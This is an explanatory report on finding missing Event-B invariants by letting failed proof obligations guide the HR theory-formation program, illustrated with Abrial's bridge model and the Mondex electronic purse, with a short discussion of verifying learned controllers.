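# Discovering invariants from failed proofs: from Event-B models to learned controllers

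## What are invariants, refinements and failed proofs, and what is a learned controller?

Event-B is a formal method, a way of describing a system mathematically so that engineers can prove properties of its behaviour before they build it. It suits systems that change in separate steps, which Hoang calls discrete transition systems in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*. Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced it as a successor to the B method, which engineers used in developing line 14 of the Paris metro. An engineer starts with a very rough model and adds detail in layers. Each layer is called a refinement and comes with formulas to prove, called proof obligations.

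Many of those proofs depend on invariants, statements about the system that are true in every state it can reach. The engineer has to supply them, and often learns that one is missing only when a proof fails. In *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation*, Llano, Ireland and Pease (2011) describe such invariants as "typically not very challenging" in theory but numerous, and they used failed proofs to guide a program that looks for them. Proving that a neural network steers a vehicle or robot safely also requires invariants, but whether a similar search could find them is a much harder question.

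### A bridge with room for d cars

Abrial's standard teaching example is a narrow bridge between a mainland and a small island. The total number of cars on the bridge and island is limited, and traffic on the bridge may run in only one direction at a time. The textbook chapter *Controlling Cars on a Bridge* develops a controller for this system in four models. The first only counts cars, the second adds the bridge, the third adds the traffic lights, and the fourth adds the sensors.

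An Event-B model has a fixed part, the context, and a changing part, the machine. Cataño (2025) describes both concisely in *pyeb*. In the first bridge model, the context holds one constant, d, the maximum number of cars allowed. The machine holds one variable, n, the total number of cars currently on the bridge and island. The two invariants are that n is a natural number and that n ≤ d.

An event has an action, which assigns new values to variables, and usually a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the event can happen. The variable n starts at 0. The event ML_out, a car leaving the mainland, has the action n := n + 1, and ML_in, a car returning, has the action n := n − 1.

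To show that an invariant holds in every reachable state, the engineer proves that it holds at the start and that every event preserves it. With I for the invariants, G for an event's guard, E for its action, s for the state before and s′ for the state after, preservation is the formula

```
I(s) ∧ G(s) ∧ s′ = E(s)  ⇒  I(s′)
```

The prover may also assume the axioms about the constants. Each event has one such obligation for each invariant, so the small model above has four.

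The chapter first writes the two events without guards, and two of the four proofs fail. One fails because n ≤ d does not imply n + 1 ≤ d, since n might equal d. The other fails because n − 1 is not a natural number when n is 0. Adding the guard n < d to ML_out and the guard 0 < n to ML_in gives the two proofs the hypotheses they lacked.

If both guards were false at once, the system would stop for good. The chapter therefore adds a requirement missing from its requirements document: "Once started, the system should work for ever". The corresponding proof obligation, that n < d or 0 < n always holds, fails when d is 0. So the chapter adds the axiom 0 < d and amends the written requirement to a limit that is "limited but positive". In *Controlling Cars on a Bridge*, a set of lecture slides on the same example, Abrial (2009) counts three errors found by proof in this model of one variable and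 two events: two missing guards and a missing axiom.

### The first refinement, and a proof that fails

The second model is more detailed and replaces n with three variables. The variable a is the number of cars on the bridge heading for the island, b the number on the island, and c the number on the bridge heading for the mainland. Modellers call n the abstract variable and a, b and c the concrete ones. The model now has four events.

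| Event | What happens | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML_out | a car drives from the mainland onto the bridge | a + b < d and c = 0 | a := a + 1 |
| IL_in | a car drives off the bridge onto the island | 0 < a | a := a − 1, b := b + 1 |
| IL_out | a car drives from the island onto the bridge | 0 < b and a = 0 | b := b − 1, c := c + 1 |
| ML_in | a car drives off the bridge onto the mainland | 0 < c | c := c − 1 |

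A refinement may add detail but must not contradict the model above it. For the two old events, this means that the concrete event may happen only when its abstract version could, and its effect must agree with the abstract effect. IL_in and IL_out have no abstract version, so they must leave n unchanged. They must also not run forever and keep the other events from happening. The chapter proves this with the quantity 2a + b, a natural number that IL_in and IL_out each lower by one.

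The condition on guards is known as guard strengthening: the concrete guard has to imply the abstract guard. For ML_out the goal is n < d. Suppose the engineer has written down the types of the new variables and nothing else about them. The obligation is then

```
d, n, a, b, c are natural numbers
0 < d
n ≤ d
a + b < d
c = 0
⊢  n < d
```

The symbol ⊢ separates the hypotheses from the goal, and the whole expression is called a sequent. This one is unprovable because nothing in it connects n to a, b and c. If d = 1, n = 1 and a = b = c = 0, every hypothesis is true but the goal is false. With these values, the island is full in the abstract model but empty in the concrete one.

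The engineer intended both models to count the same cars, so n = a + b + c. With this equation among the hypotheses, the proof is short. Since c = 0, the equation becomes n = a + b, and replacing a + b by n in the guard a + b < d gives n < d, which is the goal. The same equation makes it possible to prove the guard obligation for ML_in, where 0 < c has to imply 0 < n.

The new invariant adds proof obligations, since it too must hold at the start and every event must preserve it. These are easy to prove here. Both sides start at 0, ML_out adds one to each side, and ML_in subtracts one from each. The two island events move a car from one term of the sum to another, so the total doesn't change.

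Engineers do little of this by hand. Abrial, Butler and colleagues built the Rodin tool for Event-B, which they describe in *Rodin*. It generates the obligations from a model, runs automatic provers on them, and leaves the user to prove any that remain. ProB animates a model by executing its events one after another. It also model-checks, searching the states for one that breaks an invariant. The two tools can be used together. Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel (2026), in *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog*, export obligations from Rodin and prove them inside ProB.

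In this report, a failed proof obligation is one that the provers did not discharge. It may be false, like the one above, or true but too hard for the provers. If it is false, the error may be in the model or in what the engineer wrote about it.

### True everywhere, and still unprovable

By definition, an invariant has to hold in every reachable state. The preservation formula used to prove it is stronger, because it requires an event to lead from *any* state satisfying the invariants to another such state, even if the system can never reach the starting state.

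In the bridge example, c ≤ d is true in every reachable state, because there are never more than d cars in total and so never more than d heading home. But a proof that assumes only that the variables are natural numbers fails. It has to cover the state d = 2, a = 0, b = 1, c = 2, where c ≤ d holds and IL_out is possible, since there is a car on the island and none coming the other way. IL_out then raises c to 3, which makes the statement false. This state is unreachable, since it has three cars and the system never admits more than two, but the assumption doesn't rule it out.

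A step like this one, from a state that satisfies a candidate invariant to a state that violates it, is a counterexample to induction. An invariant is inductive if it holds in the initial state and has no such step. Since c ≤ d is true but not inductive, we need to prove a stronger statement, a + b + c ≤ d. It excludes the impossible state where this step began, every event preserves it, and it implies c ≤ d. The difficulty would go unnoticed in the full refined model, because the hypotheses already include n ≤ d and n = a + b + c, which together imply the stronger statement.

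The prover cannot simply assume that the state is reachable, because the set of reachable states is usually unknown. This set is the strongest inductive invariant, and writing it as a formula can be as hard as the original problem. In practice, an engineer looks for a condition that is weaker than the exact reachable set but still strong enough to be inductive.

### Gluing invariants and system invariants

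The equation n = a + b + c is a gluing invariant, which is an invariant that ties the state of a refined model to the state of the abstract one. The other important invariant of the refinement is a = 0 ∨ c = 0, which means that at least one of the two directions on the bridge is empty. It expresses the one-way requirement and involves only the concrete variables. Llano and colleagues classify invariants about the variables of a single model as system invariants, and these often record requirements.

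Leaving out an invariant does not always make a proof fail. In her doctoral thesis on the same line of work, *Invariant Discovery and Refinement Plans for Formal Modelling in Event-B*, Llano Rodriguez (2013) started from the bridge refinement with only the variables' types declared. Two proof obligations failed, and adding the invariant n = a + b + c was enough to discharge both. The invariant a = 0 ∨ c = 0 was also missing, but its absence caused no failures.

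Leaving out the one-way invariant causes no proof to fail, because the events already enforce one-way traffic. ML_out requires c = 0 and IL_out requires a = 0, so cars never meet, even without an invariant that forbids it. The omission starts to matter when someone edits the model. If a later engineer deletes the guard a = 0 from IL_out, the cars still add up to n, 2a + b still falls, and every remaining proof succeeds, even though cars can now meet head-on in the middle of the bridge. With the one-way invariant in place, the same edit immediately produces a failed obligation, because when a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, IL_out leads to a = 1 and c = 1. Proof failures are therefore a good guide to missing gluing invariants but a much poorer guide to missing requirements.

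### Controllers that nobody wrote by hand

The bridge model states the conditions for every decision explicitly. For example, the guard of IL_out specifies when a car may leave the island. A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to control actions. It might map camera images to steering angles, or the measured tilt of a pole to a push on the cart that balances it. Its behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, none of which need correspond to an explicit condition such as c = 0.

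On its own such a function is neither safe nor unsafe, because collisions and falls happen in the physical system around it. The object to verify is the closed loop, the controller together with the system it acts on and the sensors it reads:

```
s′ = f(s, controller(observation(s)))
```

Here s is the state of the physical system, observation(s) is what the sensors deliver, the controller turns that into an action, and f gives the next state. (If there is wind or sensor noise, f allows several next states, and a proof has to cover all of them.) The bridge development has the same shape. The chapter insists on a "closed model" that includes the environment along with the controller, and by its last refinement the sensors supply the observations, the traffic lights carry the actions and the cars are the physical system. Preservation carries over as well. For a learned controller it becomes

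```
I(s)  ⇒  I(f(s, controller(observation(s))))
```

with no separate guard, since the controller always produces some action.

Checking the states one at a time is not an option that carries over to learned controllers. For a fixed limit d, the refined bridge model has (d + 1)² reachable states, which is 121 for d = 10, and a program can visit them all. The state of the cart with its pole consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. All four are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states between any two. Rounding each to a thousand values leaves a trillion combinations and does not reliably show what happens between the rounded points. If the controller reads a small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, each with 256 shades, the number of possible images has almost ten thousand digits. Simulation runs can only sample spaces this large.

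A proof can cover infinitely many states, as the bridge proofs do by covering every positive d at once. Those proofs work because each action is a short expression like c − 1 that a prover can substitute into. A network has no such expression, and its inputs may not include the quantities that would appear in a useful invariant. For loops of this kind, researchers often look for a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates a set that the system never leaves from the unsafe states.

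The specification, the formal statement of what the system must do or avoid, can also be uncertain, meaning that its writers cannot be sure it is complete or correct. Even the bridge, a textbook exercise by an expert, began with one requirement missing and another too loosely worded. Engineers often train a controller because they could not write down the rule for good behaviour, so they may not be able to list all the bad behaviour either. A specification also rests on assumptions about the world. The bridge controller is correct only if drivers stop at red lights, and the chapter states that it guarantees nothing outside its assumptions.

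A wrong requirement can do more harm than a missing one, because a proof of it looks like success. Suppose a self-driving car's specification requires a gap of at least two metres to the vehicle in front, at any speed. A correct proof of that invariant would certify a car that follows two metres behind a lorry, which is dangerously close at motorway speed.

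## How does a failed proof steer the search for an invariant?

The failed obligation in the bridge refinement had n in its goal and a, b and c in its hypotheses, but nothing to connect them. An engineer can guess that the missing invariant relates n to some combination of a, b and c. Llano and colleagues turned that kind of guess into rules a program can follow. Their method records a run of the model and passes the recording to HR, a general-purpose program that looks for regularities in tables of examples. The method uses the failed obligation before HR runs, to set where HR should look, and again afterwards, to discard most of what HR produces. Llano Rodriguez later built much of this into a tool, HREMO.

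### How HR makes a conjecture

Simon Colton wrote HR to explore pure mathematics and named it after Hardy and Ramanujan. It uses automated theory formation, inventing concepts from examples and then proposing conjectures that relate those concepts. HR describes the data it has without working towards a target, whereas many learning programs start with one, such as a definition that has to separate one class of objects from another.

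HR stores each concept as a table. The usual demonstration starts with the numbers from 1 to 10 and a table that pairs each number with its divisors, so that 10 has four rows, for 1, 2, 5 and 10. Counting the rows for each number gives a new table of divisor counts. Keeping only the numbers with a count of 2 leaves the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, so HR has built the concept of a prime number in two steps.

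Colton calls such operations production rules. Each takes one or two tables and produces another, which further rules can use. HR had 22 of them when Llano Rodriguez used it, and she kept the seven that correspond to Event-B operators. One of these, *exists*, only drops columns from a table. The other six are easiest to follow on the bridge model, where each row of a table belongs to one state of a recorded run.

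| Rule | What it does | Example on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| split | keeps the rows in which a column has a given value | states with c = 0 |
| compose | keeps what satisfies both of two concepts | states with a = 0 and c = 0 |
| disjunct | merges two tables | states with a = 0 or c = 0 |
| negate | keeps the rows of one table that are absent from another | states with c ≠ 0 |
| numrelation | compares two numbers | states with a < b |
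| arithmetic | adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers | the value of a + b in each state |

HR makes conjectures by comparing each new table with the ones it already has. If two tables are identical, it conjectures an equivalence. In the bridge example, applying the arithmetic rule twice produces a table for a + b + c that is identical to the table for n. If one table lies wholly inside another, HR conjectures an implication. The primes up to 10 all occur in the table of non-square numbers (2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10), so HR conjectures that every prime is a non-square. If a new table is empty, HR makes a non-existence conjecture. The table of bridge states with cars heading in both directions would be empty, which gives the one-way rule.

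All of this depends on having good examples. *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, describes how HR, working on group theory with only a few groups as examples, conjectured that a times b equals b times a in every group, which is false. They had connected HR to the theorem prover OTTER and the model finder MACE, which searches for small counterexamples. MACE found the smallest group that breaks the rule, which has six elements, and HR added it to its tables and used it to test later conjectures.

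### A small model with a missing link

Llano Rodriguez uses a model with one event to explain how HR is used on Event-B. The abstract version has a single variable, full, which is true or false. The refinement replaces full with a counter x and a limit m.

```
abstract event addA:   when full = false   then full becomes true or false
concrete event addC:   when x < m          then x := x + 1
```

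At the start full is false, x is 0 and m is 3. The intention is easy to guess: something is full once the counter reaches the limit. But the model contains only the types of its variables, so guard strengthening fails, as it did on the bridge:

```
x < m  ⊢  full = false
```

ProB can execute a refined model together with the abstract model above it, so a single trace shows the variables of both. The trace here has four states.

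| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | false | false | false | true |
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| m | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

HR receives one table for each variable, with the name of the state in the first column. Without that column it could not compare the two models, since full and x have no values in common. The program then needs three steps:

1. The split rule, applied to full with the value false, produces the table S1, S2, S3.
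2. The numrelation rule, applied to x and m with the operator <, also produces the table S1, S2, S3.
3. The tables are identical, so HR conjectures that full = false if and only if x < m.

This is the missing gluing invariant, and once it is among the hypotheses the failed obligation takes one line to prove.

Llano Rodriguez had to find it by reading through HR's conjectures, and after 1,000 steps there were 2,083 of them about a model with three variables. One reason there were so many is that a concept that picks out some of four states can have only sixteen different tables, so unrelated formulas often share one.

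The conjecture also depended on the particular trace. The abstract event may set full to either value, so the abstract model allows a run in which full turns true when x is 1. In that run the two tables would differ, and HR would not make the conjecture.

### From interesting to useful

Theory formation has produced too many concepts and conjectures since it began. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM, 1976) explored set theory and number theory, using hand-written heuristics to choose what to look at next. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) recounts that these heuristics rated a concept by, for instance, the number of its examples or its links to concepts already rated interesting. Lenat presented the method as general, but later critics showed that he had written some of the heuristics for specific purposes.

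Colton's answer was a small set of general rules and a score. In the early version of HR, Colton and colleagues rated a concept higher if its table was small, if it took few steps to build, and if it sorted the examples in a way that few other concepts did. A conjecture counted as surprising if the two concepts it equated were built in largely different ways. The user set the weights. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents FERMAT, a system that generalises HR's production rules, and a method in which a language model writes the scoring function. On elementary number theory and finite fields, the learned scores led to better discoveries than fixed ones.

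The fact missing from a failed refinement proof can be unsurprising, for example that a flag stays false exactly while a counter is below its limit. Llano and colleagues therefore use the failed proof obligation to guide the search, instead of a score based on surprise.

The idea that a failed proof can guide its own repair came from a different line of work, proof planning. A proof planner assembles a proof from methods, each with preconditions that state when it applies. Ireland (1992), in *The Use of Planning Critics in Mechanizing Inductive Proofs*, added critics. A critic is built like a method, except that its preconditions describe a situation in which the method fails, and it carries instructions for patching the plan (Bundy, 1996). Ireland and Bundy (1996), in *Productive use of failure in inductive proof*, used these failures to find missing lemmas and generalisations, which most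 provers of the time left to the user. Andrew Ireland also co-wrote the Event-B work with two others. That work uses the failure to narrow the search and takes candidates from the recorded run, rather than applying a stored patch.

### Configuring HR from the failed obligation

HR can combine each new concept with every other concept through every applicable rule, often with several settings per rule. It tries these combinations in the order set by an agenda and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it may never reach an invariant far down the agenda. Two configuration heuristics address this problem.

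One heuristic prioritises concepts that occur in the failed obligation. Variables and constants from the goal go to the top of the agenda, followed by those from the hypotheses and then the rest of the model. The heuristic also picks out compound expressions that HR could build with its own rules. In the small model, the goal yields full and the hypothesis yields x and m. The compound expressions are full = false and x < m, the two concepts that the missing invariant equates. Llano and colleagues justify the order by experience, because starting from the goal was enough in most of their cases. The order also makes logical sense, because if the hypotheses put no relevant constraint on a variable in the goal, the proof cannot succeed until some new hypothesis mentions that variable.

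The other configuration heuristic turns on only the production rules that match operators in the failed obligation. A comparison such as < enables numrelation, and a plus or minus sign enables arithmetic. A named value from a finite set, like false or the colour of a traffic light, enables split. Compose, disjunct and negate are always on, because Event-B is written in the language of sets and these rules correspond to intersection, union and complement. The heuristic assumes that a missing invariant tends to resemble the obligation that needs it. This works well in the bridge example, where the hypothesis a + b < d contains a plus sign, which enables the rule required for n = a + b + c. But if the invariant requires an operator that the obligation lacks, and the rule for that operator is off, HR cannot form the invariant in that run.

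With both heuristics in place, HR made 23 conjectures about the small model instead of 2,083.

### Filtering what HR produces

Five filtering heuristics then work through the output, in this order:

1. Keep an equivalence or implication only if a prioritised concept makes up one whole side of it, and a non-existence conjecture only if a prioritised concept occurs in it. A conjecture about other parts of the model is unlikely to help with this proof. The filter starts with concepts from the goal, for the same reason as the agenda does.
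2. Drop any conjecture that has the same variable on both sides, or twice in a non-existence conjecture. Invariants in Event-B, gluing invariants above all, typically relate different variables.
3. Drop any conjecture that follows from another one. A theorem prover makes the comparison, and it saves the user from reading the same fact in several versions.
4. Keep only conjectures that discharge at least one failed obligation when the prover may use them as a hypothesis. This is what the search is for.
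5. Among the conjectures that discharge an obligation, keep those that cause the fewest new failures. Each new failure means more work later.

The quickest filters run first. Checking for prioritised concepts and repeated variables only involves comparing symbols, whereas the later filters call theorem provers, and counting new failures requires regenerating the changed model's proof obligations. Llano Rodriguez states that a different order would give the same result and only take longer, but the position of the filter that keeps the most general conjectures can change the result. Suppose a strong conjecture is true on the trace but false elsewhere, and a weaker one that follows from it is true everywhere. The filter discards the weaker one before any prover has checked whether the events preserve either of them.

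If the concepts in the goal lead to nothing useful, the filters start again with the concepts in the hypotheses. The process ends without a result when no conjecture discharges any failed obligation.

In the small model, two conjectures passed all five filters: the equivalence that Llano Rodriguez had found by hand, and the implication that full is false whenever x ≠ m. Either is enough to complete the failed proof, since x < m implies x ≠ m, and neither causes a new failure. When x reaches m, the equivalence requires full to be true, while the implication allows either value. The tool presents both, and the engineer decides which one expresses the design.

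### Purses that change status

A more realistic example comes from Mondex, an electronic purse on a smart card that the bank NatWest developed. Butler and Yadav modelled its money-transfer protocol in Event-B through a long chain of refinements. The last refinement changes only how the model records each purse's status. The abstract model has ten sets of purses, one for each status. A purse that is waiting to send money belongs to the set idleFP and moves to eprP, for "expecting request", when a transfer begins. The concrete model replaces the ten sets with a single function, statusF, which maps each purse to a status such as IDLEF or EPR.

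An event called StartFrom begins the transfer for a purse p1. In the abstract model its guard requires p1 to be in idleFP. In the concrete model it requires statusF to map p1 to IDLEF. Without a gluing invariant, guard strengthening fails again (three more hypotheses, about the details of the transfer, make no difference):

```
p1 ↦ IDLEF ∈ statusF  ⊢  p1 ∈ idleFP
```

What the proof lacks is the statement that idleFP contains exactly the purses that statusF maps to IDLEF. In Event-B's notation this is

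```
idleFP = statusF⁻¹[{IDLEF}]
```

and each of the other nine sets needs a similar equation.

The model does not list any particular purses, so ProB made up five for the simulation. Part of the trace looks like this:

| State | Purses in idleFP | Values of statusF |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | 3 | 3: IDLEF |
| S6 | 3, 5 | 3: IDLEF, 5: IDLEF |
| S7 | 5 | 3: EPR, 5: IDLEF |
| S8 | 5 | 3: EPR, 5: IDLEF |
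| S9 | none | 3: EPR, 5: EPR |

The trace continues to S59. Each row in HR's table for statusF has a state, a purse and a status. HR splits this table on the value IDLEF, which leaves eighteen rows, and then drops the status column. The resulting rows are identical to those in the table for idleFP, which gives the equivalence.

Without guidance, HR made the right conjecture at step 433, and after 1,000 steps it had made 4,545 conjectures. The configuration heuristics find idleFP in the goal and statusF in the hypotheses. They ignore p1, which is a parameter of the event and not part of the state. IDLEF is a value from a finite set, so the heuristics enable the split rule and select "purses with status IDLEF" as a compound concept to build. With this configuration, HR made the right conjecture after one step and 2,134 conjectures in total, which were then filtered.

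| Conjectures remaining | Small model | Mondex purse status |
|---|---|---|
| HR without configuration | 2,083 | 4,545 |
| HR with configuration | 23 | 2,134 |
| about prioritised concepts | 14 | 85 |
| no variable repeated | 14 | 82 |
| most general only | 7 | 49 |
| discharges the failed obligation | 2 | 1 |
| fewest new failures | 2 | 1 |

In the Mondex run, configuration only halves the number of conjectures. Its larger benefit is the move from step 433 to step 1, because an unguided search in a bigger model could easily hit the cut-off first. Most of the reduction comes from asking for conjectures about idleFP, which removes 96 per cent of them. The filter against repeated variables removes three conjectures. Of the 49 that reach the proof test, 46 are non-existence conjectures, and none of those helps with the proof. One of the other three is an equivalence that does help, and it is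 the missing invariant.

These figures come from a partly manual process. HREMO carries out the configuration and the first three filters. Llano Rodriguez applied the last two filters, which involve the failed proof most directly, by hand. She also translated HR's formulas into Event-B notation by hand. She expected that further work could automate these steps.

The search was also slow. In *The HR3 Discovery System*, Colton, Ramezani and Llano reran an earlier Mondex refinement with HR and with a rewritten version, HR3. HR needed three sessions averaging 664 seconds, and 648 of those seconds were spent removing redundant conjectures with a theorem prover. HR3 replaces the prover with a test on random data. It fills tables of the same shape as its input tables with random entries and compares the rows that support each conjecture. If the rows supporting one conjecture always support another,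 HR3 treats the second as redundant. It kept all nine invariants the refinement needed in one 39-second session. The test can discard conjectures that are not redundant, but Colton and colleagues accept this because such conjectures usually have very few supporting examples.

### The trace samples, the prover covers the rest

HREMO uses ProB to run the model for 100 random steps. Llano Rodriguez chose that number after talking to Colton, because fewer steps might not be representative and more could make the tables too large for HR. For most models, 100 states are a tiny fraction of those the system can reach, but this is acceptable because the method never relies on the trace to establish anything.

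A trace can only refute a relation, not prove it. HR does not propose any relation that a recorded state contradicts, which eliminates many false statements with very little computation. The prover then works on the surviving formulas without visiting states, so the method never needs a list of the reachable states. The small model's trace contains only the limit m = 3, but the guard obligation covers every natural number m and every x below it. Likewise, ProB simulated five purses, but a proof of the Mondex equation covers any number of them.

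A conjecture can discharge the failed obligation and still be false. For example, the claim that every purse is always in idleFP would discharge the StartFrom obligation, since p1 is a purse. But the trace refutes the claim, because purse 3 has left idleFP by S7. Even if the trace had been too short to show this, adding the claim as an invariant would have produced a new obligation that the prover could not discharge, because StartFrom removes p1 from idleFP and so does not preserve the claim.

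A conjecture can also produce new failures when it is true but not inductive, like c ≤ d on the bridge. The last filter therefore selects for the fewest new failures instead of requiring none. The remaining failures become the input for another round, with a new configuration and a new run of HR. The candidates count as proved invariants only when a round ends with no failed obligations.

The quality of the trace still matters. A run that visits few kinds of state lets more false conjectures through to the provers. It also gives different concepts the same table, and HR then keeps only one of those concepts for further work, which can hide a useful conjecture. Llano and colleagues found that ProB's limits on set size and integer range had restricted their Mondex traces, and therefore the invariants HR could discover.

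If the provers cannot complete a proof that exists, the filters reject a genuine invariant, and Llano Rodriguez had no remedy for that. The method also assumes that the refinement is correct except for a missing invariant. If the model itself is wrong, there may be no such invariant for HR to find.

*Semi-Automated Design Space Exploration for Formal Modelling* (Grov, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) proposed a looser search for such cases. HR would run without a restricted choice of production rules, its tables would record events as well as variables, and it would also report near-conjectures, which are true in most but not all examples. The paper gives the example of a bank transfer in which the sum of all balances should stay constant. The debit event breaks this property because the money has left one account and not yet reached the other. An exact comparison of tables rejects the property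 if the trace contains such a state, but reporting it as a near-conjecture would keep it and draw attention to the states in which it fails.

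## How well did the method work, and what did it miss?

Llano Rodriguez tested the method on seven Event-B models, which contain 23 refinement steps. In each model she kept only the invariants that declare the variables' types, so proofs failed wherever a step needed other invariants. HREMO found enough invariants to discharge every failed obligation in 15 of the steps. In five steps some failures remained, and in the other three no proof failed, so HREMO had no failures to analyse.

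| Model | Steps | All failures discharged | Some remained | No failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two vending machines | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars on a bridge | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Location access controller | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mondex | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Flash file system | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

She developed the heuristics on five of these steps (the traffic light, the two vending machines and the first two bridge refinements), so success on those is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere. She then left the heuristics unchanged for the other 18 steps. Of these, 15 had failed obligations, and the method cleared ten of the 15, which is probably the fairer measure of how well it works.

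The experiments also began from complete designs, most of them published with their invariants. When a proof fails halfway through a project, an engineer doesn't know whether an invariant is missing or the model is wrong. This uncertainty arose once even in these experiments, when proof failures that HREMO could not clear exposed an error in Llano Rodriguez's reconstruction of Mondex.

One round of the search took between 20 and 588 seconds, not counting the time spent generating the trace or the manual work on the last two filters. The longest case was the sixth Mondex model, which needed nine rounds and about fifty invariants. Its recorded times add up to 51 minutes.

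The number of invariants found is a poor measure of success, because the same fact can be written as one invariant or several. Event-B's partition predicate states that several sets make up a whole without overlapping. HREMO instead uses one invariant for the union and one for each pair of sets that must not overlap, so a partition into five sets takes eleven invariants. This is partly why HREMO produced 52 invariants for the sixth Mondex model, while the published development has 13.

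For gluing invariants, Llano Rodriguez describes the results as almost identical to the published sets, apart from three Mondex steps that HR could not handle. This description seems generous. The fourth Mondex model has eight published gluing invariants and HREMO found four, although one of those implies two of the published ones. The sixth model has ten published gluing invariants and HREMO found seven.

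All seven models are in Event-B. Llano and colleagues expect the approach to work in other formal methods that support simulation, but the evidence is a worked example, not a run of the tool. Llano Rodriguez took a vending machine specified in Z, an older formal notation, and showed which concepts and production rules HREMO would select. The missing condition is that the machine is free exactly when the customer has entered no digits. HR had found equivalences of this kind before.

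### Three rounds on Mondex

The rounds depend on each other, as in the refinement from the third Mondex model to the fourth. Butler and Yadav had found the invariants for this refinement by hand, also in three rounds, by studying failed proofs.

The third model puts each money transfer in one of four sets: idle, pending, recover or ended. The fourth gives each side its own status. The paying purse starts in idleF, waits for a request (epr), sends the money and waits for an acknowledgement (epa). The receiving purse starts in idleT and then waits for the money (epv). If a side aborts while waiting, the transfer moves to a set such as abortepa or abortepv. The sets in this model contain transfers, while those in the final refinement contain purses.

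With only the types declared, five obligations failed. One had the goal t ∈ idle, three had the goal t ∈ pending and one had the goal t ∈ recover. The first, without the hypotheses that play no part in the argument, is

```
t ∈ epr
t ∈ epv ∪ abortepv
⊢  t ∈ idle
```

The hypotheses use only the new statuses and the goal uses an old one, so the proof needs a link between them. With HREMO's configuration, HR generated 7,296 conjectures. The filters then reduced that number as follows.

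| Filter | Conjectures left |
|---|---|
| about idle, pending or recover | 227 |
| no variable repeated | 207 |
| most general only | 102 |
| discharges a failed obligation | 6 |
| fewest new failures | 4 |

The two large cuts come from using the failed proofs. Asking for conjectures about the variables in the goals removes 97 per cent of the output, and asking for conjectures that complete a proof removes 94 per cent of what reaches that test. These are the six that passed it:

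| Conjecture | Obligations discharged | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| abortepr ∪ epr ⊆ idle | the one about idle | 2 |
| idleF ∪ epr ⊆ idle | the one about idle | 1 |
| idleT ∪ epr ⊆ idle | the one about idle | 2 |
| epv ∩ (epa ∪ abortepa) ⊆ pending | two about pending | 2 |
| epa ∩ (epv ∪ abortepv) ⊆ pending | the third about pending | 3 |
| recover = abortepa ∩ abortepv | the one about recover | 0 |

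The last filter chose only among the three conjectures about idle, and it kept the one with a single new failure. The proof needs only epr ⊆ idle, which all three imply. If HR proposed that shorter statement, the filter for the most general conjectures would have discarded it. The equation for recover also makes sense as a description of the protocol. A transfer needs recovery when the payer has sent the money and given up waiting for an acknowledgement, while the receiver has given up waiting for the money.

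Adding the four invariants produced six new failures, all because the provers could not show that events preserve them. One event, for example, removes a transfer t from both epr and idle:

```
idleF ∪ epr ⊆ idle
t ∈ epr
⊢  (epr \ {t}) ∪ idleF ⊆ idle \ {t}
```

If t were also in idleF, it would still be on the left after the event but no longer on the right. In a real run the paying side is never idle and waiting for a request at the same time, but the hypotheses don't exclude that state. It is a counterexample to induction, like the impossible state with three cars that blocked the proof of c ≤ d on the bridge.

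The second round found four invariants that exclude such states:

```
idleF ∩ epr = ∅
epa ∩ abortepa = ∅
epv ∩ abortepv = ∅
idleT ∩ (epa ∪ abortepa) = ∅
```

The first three invariants prevent one side from having two statuses. The fourth prevents the payer from having sent money while the receiver is still idle. Adding these four discharged all six obligations but caused two new failures. In the third round, adding idleT ∩ (epv ∪ abortepv) = ∅ discharged both, and no failures remained.

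The four invariants from the first round are gluing invariants, and the five later ones are system invariants, which describe a single model. Here, the method found the system invariants because the gluing invariants could not be proved without them.

Butler and Yadav used 17 invariants for this refinement. Eight of HREMO's nine are among them, and the ninth, idleF ∪ epr ⊆ idle, implies two more. These figures come from the thesis; Llano and colleagues had counted eleven discovered invariants in 2011. Llano Rodriguez regards some of the others as new requirements, which this refinement doesn't need. Some become necessary in later refinements, where their absence would cause new failures and HREMO could try again to find them.

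### Invariants that HR could not express

Most of the unsolved steps failed because HR had no way to build the concept that the invariant needed. The second Mondex model separates money in a purse from money in transit. Its missing gluing invariant says that a purse's balance in the abstract model equals its balance in the concrete model plus the amounts of its pending outgoing transfers:

```
abal(p) = bal(p) + sum(am[pfrom[{p}]])
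```

Here sum takes a set of numbers and returns their total. A cell in one of HR's tables can hold at most one element, so HR cannot represent a function whose input is a set. HR can add two columns, but this cannot replace sum because the number of pending transfers varies across purses and states.

In the third Mondex model the obstacle was the order of the columns. The relation pfrom pairs each purse with its pending outgoing transfers, and the function from pairs each transfer with the purse that pays. The missing invariant says that they agree:

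```
pfrom⁻¹ = pending ◁ from
```

HR constructed the right-hand side, which is the function `from` restricted to pending transfers. The left-hand side is `pfrom` with its two columns swapped, and HR has no production rule that swaps columns. It had one table with t1 next to purse 3 and another with purse 3 next to t1, but could not match the two as the same fact. Two of the four invariants missing from the seventh Mondex model need the same operation.

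The eighth Mondex model needs an inequality requiring every sequence number that a purse has used to be at most the purse's current sequence number. HR's numrelation rule makes such comparisons, but only between tables with two columns, a limit Colton set to keep the search small. The tables here have three columns, for the state, the purse and the number, and dropping one first would lose track of which number belongs to which purse.

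These gaps look fixable. Llano Rodriguez proposed a rule that reorders columns and a setting that lets numrelation handle wider tables. Supporting sets would take more work because every production rule would need revising. Each addition also gives HR more ways to combine concepts, which would enlarge the search that the failed obligation is used to guide.

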